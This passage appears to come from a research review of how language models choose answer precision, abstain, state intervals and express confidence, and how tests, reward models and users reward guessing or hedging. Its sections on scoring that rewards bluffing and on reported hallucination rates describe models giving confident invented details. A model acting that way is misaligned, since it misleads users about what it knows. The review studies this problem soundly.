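For the three smaller models, training beat the best fixed level on both dates and places, although LFM's advantage on dates was negligible. The researchers chose the fixed level after seeing the results, which made it harder to beat. But training also had an advantage, because it could make the models abstain more often, while shortening their answers could not.

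Training did not beat the best fixed level for Gemma, the largest model. A further test suggests one possible reason. Ellinger and Groh asked about subjects they had left out of the training, such as who wrote a book or owns a building, and compared each trained model's answers with the original's. They ranked a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, and they preferred the more specific of two right answers. The trained version of each smaller model won far more often than it lost. Gemma's trained version won 14% of comparisons and lost 47%, even though it gave more correct answers than the original. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons it lost, it gave a wrong answer where the original abstained.

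By the same rule, completely generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. The rule heavily favors caution because it rewards avoiding errors even when an answer says almost nothing.

The trained models broadened their answers more often on questions where the original model had been less confident, so training didn't simply make all answers broader. Confidence was measured by the probability the original model gave to the words of its answer. The pattern held for all four models on three sets of questions, but its strength varied. The odds of broadening at low confidence were about 11 times those at high confidence for Qwen on one set, but only 1.3 times for LFM on another.

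### When the replies agree on a wrong answer

Agreement between replies shows what a model consistently produces, not what is true. Ellinger and Groh give examples of both success and failure. Gemma originally said that the film director David Lean died on April 20, 1991. All 20 of its sampled replies agreed on April 1991, and the trained model gave only the month, which was right. (He died on April 16.)

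All 20 replies gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. The trained model shortened "January 29, 1898" to "1898". The shorter answer is still wrong, but a listener might trust it more, because a speaker who gives only the year seems to be leaving out what they don't know.

Requiring more agreement among a model's replies helps some models and hurts others. Ellinger and Groh compared several thresholds by scoring the answers they would have trained on at each one. Raising the threshold from 16 of 20 replies to all 20 increased the score of Gemma's dates from 26 to 36, but reduced the score of LFM's places from 30 to 17. These comparisons are rough because each threshold left out different questions. The researchers trained all the models at the same single threshold, so they can't say whether a stricter one would have stopped Gemma from answering when it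 should have abstained.

### Training models to give more detail

A model can also be less specific than it needs to be. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have named the hospital. The researchers trained models on 3,000 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. They trained a model to answer one level more specifically if its answer was correct, and to say "I don't know" if it was wrong.

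They then trained it further with a reward of 1/√*j* for a correct answer, where *j* is 1 for the finest level, 2 for the next and so on. The reward was 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering is better than abstaining if the answer's chance of being right is above 50% at the finest level, or above 67% at the fourth level.

On the test by Yona and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rose in accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%. Its informativeness score, which gives more credit for more specific correct answers, rose from 53.4 to 64.2. The test's original measure of accuracy leaves out abstentions, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from declining hard questions. But abstentions score zero on informativeness, so the gain in that score must have come from a larger number of correct answers, more specific ones, or both.

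In two-thirds of the training questions, the more informative answer listed more items, such as more of the awards a person had won, rather than more precise details. The method also takes the extra information from the correct answers, whether or not the model already had it. Ellinger and Groh avoided this by training each model only on information it had already produced or recognized.

### Broadening doubtful claims in long answers

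A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a model may be confident of most of them but not all. A model that abstained would withhold the whole biography because of a few doubtful details. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard, which said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Bard would have been right if it had said only that the telescope "has taken pictures" of such planets.

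One method splits an answer into separate claims, and the model rates its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a chosen level, the model writes a series of broader versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that reaches the chosen level, or drops the claim if none does, then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They measured how informative a claim was by estimating how many people or things it could apply to. Wikidata lists 20,313 people born in London and 135,340 born in England, so "born in London" counts as more informative than "born in England".

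The researchers plotted the error rate against the share of information kept and measured the area under the curve (smaller is better). For biographies, broadening doubtful claims gave an area 21% smaller than deleting them, and for the other subjects the area was 13% smaller. Broadening also gave an area 7% to 8% smaller than letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without first listing and rating broader versions.

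Simpler methods did worse. Models that were only told to match their level of detail to their uncertainty had an error rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher for the same amount of information. Combining five complete answers, an adaptation of Yona and colleagues' method, did even worse.

The editing depends on the model's own confidence ratings, so a wrong claim stays in the answer if its rating is high. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, used the available evidence instead. They wrote one broader version of each claim, estimated how well the evidence supported each version, and then kept the original, used the broader version or deleted the claim.

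They applied this to GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions, which contained 11,705 claims. In the last column of the table, an original claim counts as 1, a broader version as 0.6 and a deleted claim as 0.

| Treatment | Claims left | Share supported by evidence | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% |
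| Broaden or delete, preset cutoffs | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% |
| Broaden or delete, cutoffs fitted to other answers | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Broaden or delete, with perfect judgment | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% |

Withholding whole answers was by far the most wasteful way to avoid errors. Broadening claims was only slightly better than deleting them. Judging from the figures, the version with fitted cutoffs broadened about 260 claims and deleted 620, while the version with preset cutoffs broadened about 2,100, most of them needlessly.

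Even with perfect judgment, broadening would have fixed only about 250 of the 900 unsupported claims, because the broader versions of the others were unsupported too. Broadening may therefore help less when a strong model is wrong about more than the details. The benefit could be larger with several broader versions to choose from, as in Goren and colleagues' method.

### Numerical intervals from language models

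Researchers have also asked models for intervals, much as they ask people. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used questions that called for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers in powers of ten. In the main test, 99% intervals from small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

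Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence made almost no difference to how often its intervals contained the correct answer. The rate was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no correlation between the confidence requested and the width of models' intervals. People's intervals show the same pattern.

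Newer models do give wider intervals when asked for more confidence, but not wide enough. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about events after their training data ended, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of news articles first. No model's intervals contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst with 61.5%. When the researchers asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the intervals became wider each time, but the gap between the requested confidence and the hit rate grew.

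These hit rates are better than the 30% to 60% that people usually achieve with 90% intervals. But the questions were different, and people in those experiments couldn't look anything up, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better calibrated than people.

When the request for an interval didn't mention a confidence level, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. Most models also did worse on large numbers, with hit rates above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10 but below 65% when it was over 100,000. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that students had a similar difficulty when estimating figures in the billions.

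Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it could see only part of the range of values it considers possible. This resembles the theory that people think of a few values and mistake their spread for the full range. The hypothesis would explain why the hit rate stays the same when a higher confidence level is requested, since a model with access to only 65% of the possibilities can't give a 99% interval. It fits the newer models less well, because their intervals widen.

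A simple correction brought the hit rate close to 99%. The researchers measured how far the truth had fallen outside a model's intervals on earlier questions, then widened all its new intervals by enough to have included 99% of those earlier answers. A fixed correction suits people less well because they differ so much in their overprecision, whereas the same model can answer both sets of questions. The correction could still fail if the new questions were of a different kind.

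### Whether models can tell which answers are doubtful

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested how well models account for the fact that a wider range is more likely to contain the true answer. They gave 11 models a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, and asked for a guess at the age of death. The models also estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual chances from US life tables.

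For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The wider margin therefore raised their confidence by only 46 percentage points, while it raised their chance of being right by 82. The students tested by Goldsmith and colleagues made a similar mistake when they compared fine and coarse answers.

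The models differed greatly. The five designed to reason at length before answering were almost perfectly calibrated overall, with average confidence of 53.5% against a real chance of 54.2%. The correlation between their confidence and the real chance was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, was about as confident on hard questions as on easy ones. Some models may have seen the life tables in training, so they might do worse on unfamiliar questions.

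A model's written answer can also leave out information about the model's uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to possible answers. At requested levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, these intervals contained the truth 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. The intervals that the model wrote contained the truth about 60% of the time.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer seems to come from the user or from the model itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four options to questions with only one right answer, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on how confidence was measured, the average total was 135% to 243% when the user proposed the answers, and 198% to 315% when the same answers appeared to be the model's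 own.

In some direct comparisons, people judged their own accuracy better than models did. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people answered 66% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly. Models of similar accuracy were far more overconfident, especially when they were less certain. In a study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people became less overconfident after doing a task, while the models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident, even when they had done badly. That study included early versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, so newer models may do better.

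### Whether models act on their doubts

The students that Goldsmith and colleagues studied chose how precisely to answer largely according to their confidence. The models that Yona and colleagues tested gave specific details even when their answers to the same question were inconsistent on those details, which is a sign of doubt.

Models adjust the width of their intervals to some extent. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all 11 models tended to give wider intervals when the middle of the interval was further from the truth. Their measure may exaggerate this, because they divided both the width and the error by the true value. If a model guesses ten times too high, this measure will show both a large error and a wide interval, even if the interval is no wider than usual relative to the guess.

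Sometimes an instruction alone improves a model's score. Ellinger and Groh told the original models to give the most specific answer they could rely on, a less specific one if they were unsure of the details, and no answer if nothing was reliable. Gemma's score on places rose from 19 to 33, higher than with training or any other method they tried. Its score on dates rose from −3 to 7, though other methods improved that score more. The instruction made little difference to the scores of LFM and Qwen, and Ministral's score on places fell from −12 to −25.

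Gemma was the largest of the four models, so stronger models may follow such an instruction better and need special training less. One model is weak evidence for this, and Gemma is much less capable than the best commercial models. Goren and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and found that a similar instruction left more errors in its biographies than rating and broadening each claim separately did. The difference in biographies was 14 percentage points for the same amount of information, but it was less than 2 points for questions on other subjects.

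## What graders and users reward when an assistant is unsure

Language models may give details they are unsure of partly because testing and training reward it. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and the models that developers use to score answers during training tend to mark down expressions of doubt. There is much less evidence on how graders and users treat an answer that is broad but stated without hedging, such as "1879" instead of a full date.

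### Why a test can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. On the most common kind of test, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or a blank scores 0. A student who is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank. A student who wants the highest mark should therefore always guess, even with a 1% chance of being right.

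Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. On most of these tests, a model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

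This is a mathematical argument and a survey of tests, not an experiment that trained models under different scoring rules. Scoring is not the only cause of false details. Models first learn by imitating large amounts of text, and some facts appear too rarely for them to learn. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

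### What scoring does to a coarse answer

Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". Whether a test encourages this depends on whether the grader accepts the broader answer. Using the earlier date-of-birth example, the table shows the average score for each answer under three scoring rules.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Only the exact date counts | Any correct answer counts | Correct coarse answers score 0, errors −1 |
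|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Year | 75% | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Decade | 92% | 0 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| Century | 99% | 0 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the exact date counts, naming only the year earns no more than not answering, so the speaker should guess the date. If any correct answer counts, the speaker should name the century or something even vaguer. If a coarse answer can lose a point but never gain one, the speaker should say "I don't know".

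None of these rules makes the year or the decade the best answer. To favor either one, a test would have to reject answers that are too broad or give more credit for more precise ones. Ellinger and Groh's scale gives more credit for precision, and under it this speaker should name the decade.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A correct answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so someone who is exactly 75% sure would score 0 on average by answering, the same as by saying "I don't know". With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

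They want models to give the most useful response that meets the stated target. This is close to the satisficing rule that Goldsmith and colleagues found in students, except that the person asking sets the confidence criterion. But the penalty alone would not produce this behavior with dates. If only the exact date counted, the speaker in the table would say "I don't know" at a target of 75%. If any correct answer counted, the speaker would still name the century.

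Rewarding answers for being specific also requires a grader that can judge how specific they are. When Ellinger and Groh asked two people to compare the specificity of answers in 200 pairs, the two agreed on only 68% of the pairs. A language model matched their final joint verdicts 73.5% of the time. Dates are much easier to grade, because a simple program can identify a day as more specific than a year.

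### How often current models guess

Some newer tests do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, each with a short, exact answer. Models can't look anything up and are told to answer only if they are confident.

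One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal product to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect and "25" is partially correct, meaning accurate but not at the right level of detail. The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero, as in the last column of the table above.

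The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly out of all the questions it did not get right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. It is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

In November 2026, the guessing rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

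A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still score lower because it guesses. Before GPT-6.2 came out, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68%, but its main score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

Guessing can fall quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The company has since changed the questions, so the 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

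Artificial Analysis (2026) now includes a penalty for guessing in its overall ranking of models, giving accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. The ranking may still discourage many guesses, even though accuracy has twice the weight. Suppose non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 60% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 10%. One more guess then improves its expected ranking score only if the guess has at least a 59% chance of being right. Such a model declined or answered too coarsely on nearly all the questions it missed, so each new error raises its hallucination rate noticeably.

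These figures measure whether models guess or abstain, not how well they choose the grain of their answers. A correct but coarse answer lowers the hallucination rate just as much as "I don't know" does, so Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could reflect many abstentions, many coarse answers or some of each. The questions also specify the form of the answer, so a model that says "25" when asked for a decimal place has failed to follow the instructions, though "25" might be what the user needs on an ordinary question.

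### How raters and reward models treat doubt

Developers also have people compare or rate an assistant's answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, this process can teach the assistant to avoid them.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that both reward models and people rated answers lower when they expressed doubt. The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatically certain ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human raters showed no preference for expressions of certainty but tended to reject answers that expressed doubt. Models trained on ratings expressed certainty more often than doubt, while models without this training did the opposite. The human choices came from existing collections of rated answers,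 so the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which only the wording of an answer changed. Five reward models scored answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Ideally, a reward model would score the plain version higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

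Fein and colleagues largely corrected this without retraining the reward models. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The models then scored plain answers higher when they could already pick out the right answer, and hedged answers higher when they could not.

The hedge in this experiment resembles the "not sure" that people disliked in human advisers. People did not mind ranges, so reward models might also score a range higher than a statement of doubt.

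Training can also reward too much doubt. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training models to write image captions using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model might avoid being marked wrong by hedging everything, so the researchers reduce the reward for excessive hedging. Each caption is allowed some uncertain phrases, and longer captions are allowed more. Going one phrase over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and going five over cuts it by about 39%. A judge that penalized errors but ignored lost detail could similarly encourage overly broad answers.

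There is little evidence on how raters and reward models respond to an answer's precision, and the results for hedging may not carry over. The answer "1879" contains no words of doubt, so a reward model that penalizes such words would not mark it down for that reason. A rater comparing it with "March 10, 1879" might still prefer the full date, because the rater can see the extra detail without knowing whether it is right. Yaniv and Foster's point that listeners notice vagueness sooner than error suggests that raters would prefer the full date.

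Researchers could test this by showing raters three answers to the same question, such as "March 10, 1879", "probably March 10, 1879" and "1879", and telling only some of them the true date. If only the raters who didn't know the true date preferred the full date, their preference would come from being unable to check the answer, not from a general taste for detail.

### How people use an assistant's answers

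Experiments with users have also tested hedging more than how precise the answer is. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes controlled studies in which the way an AI system worded its uncertainty changed how much people relied on its answers. Access to sources sometimes helped people notice errors, but citations could increase trust even when they barely supported the answer. In one study, people relied less on answers when the model expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure".

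Relying less on hedged answers helps only if those answers are wrong more often. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of all wrong answers carried no hedge. A user who rejected every hedged answer would lose some correct ones and still accept most of the wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, hedging would identify the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

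It is unclear whether broad answers from an assistant lead to better decisions than precise ones, because studies comparing how people use the two are hard to find. There is better evidence on what happens when an assistant asks about the user's needs before answering.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, each with a list of requirements. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, a user who needed a lock installed within a week might say they would rather install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

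| Measure | Assistant answered at once | Assistant asked questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers that people accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers that people accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed answers where people pointed out the flaw | 38% | 30% (not a significant difference) |

The questions made people more satisfied and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. They did not help people tell correct answers from flawed ones. The gap in acceptance between the two was 24 percentage points with the questions and 22 without them.

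People were especially likely to miss a flaw in the answer when it was in a part the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of answers with such a flaw, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel the assistant has understood them, so they check its answer less.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because people who answered questions received more suitable recommendations. The assistant followed the preferences it asked about and otherwise chose between the options at random. This difference doesn't justify accepting a lock that arrives too late. But the decisions were hypothetical, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

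A small pilot study suggests that users rarely notice false details. Twenty-one people each evaluated one correct answer, one that broke a requirement, and one with a factual error that contradicted its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the factual error. If most users are like this, they will seldom mark an assistant down for giving a wrong date, but they can easily do so for giving only the year.

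### How an assistant's position differs from a human speaker's

People may avoid giving vague answers or saying "I don't know" too often, partly to protect their reputation. An assistant has no personal reputation to protect, but training on ratings can create a similar pressure, and its developer may worry that a rival's product will seem better informed.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where someone who makes up birthdays is soon embarrassed. An assistant seldom meets the user again after an error. The user may discover the mistake weeks later and never report it, and meanwhile the same model may give the same wrong answer to many other people. Conversation records don't help much because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes, they contain what users say next but not what they privately believe or later decide.

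An assistant can test its own consistency more easily than a person can, because it can answer the same question many times independently, while a person will usually remember their first answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. The answers had nothing useful in common, so abstaining would have been better than giving a less precise answer.

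An assistant can also give its best guess with a range. People can too, but in conversation they may not have time to work one out. Readers of human estimates lost little or no trust when the best guess came with a range, though they might react differently to an assistant. Numbers are not always the best way to express doubt. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which sounds unnatural and gives the listener almost no information.

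Finally, an assistant can ask what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues say that a test's penalty for errors should ideally reflect the harm those errors would do, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task. In conversation, an assistant can find out whether a date of birth is for a classroom timeline or an official form. A human expert could ask too, but a witness answering a police officer or a student taking an exam usually can't.

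Asking a clarifying question takes the user's time, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that it may also make people less careful. An assistant can instead state its assumptions, so the user can correct them without having to answer a question first. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out information needed to identify what they were about. When models answered these questions instead of asking for clarification, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information only 5.7% of the time.
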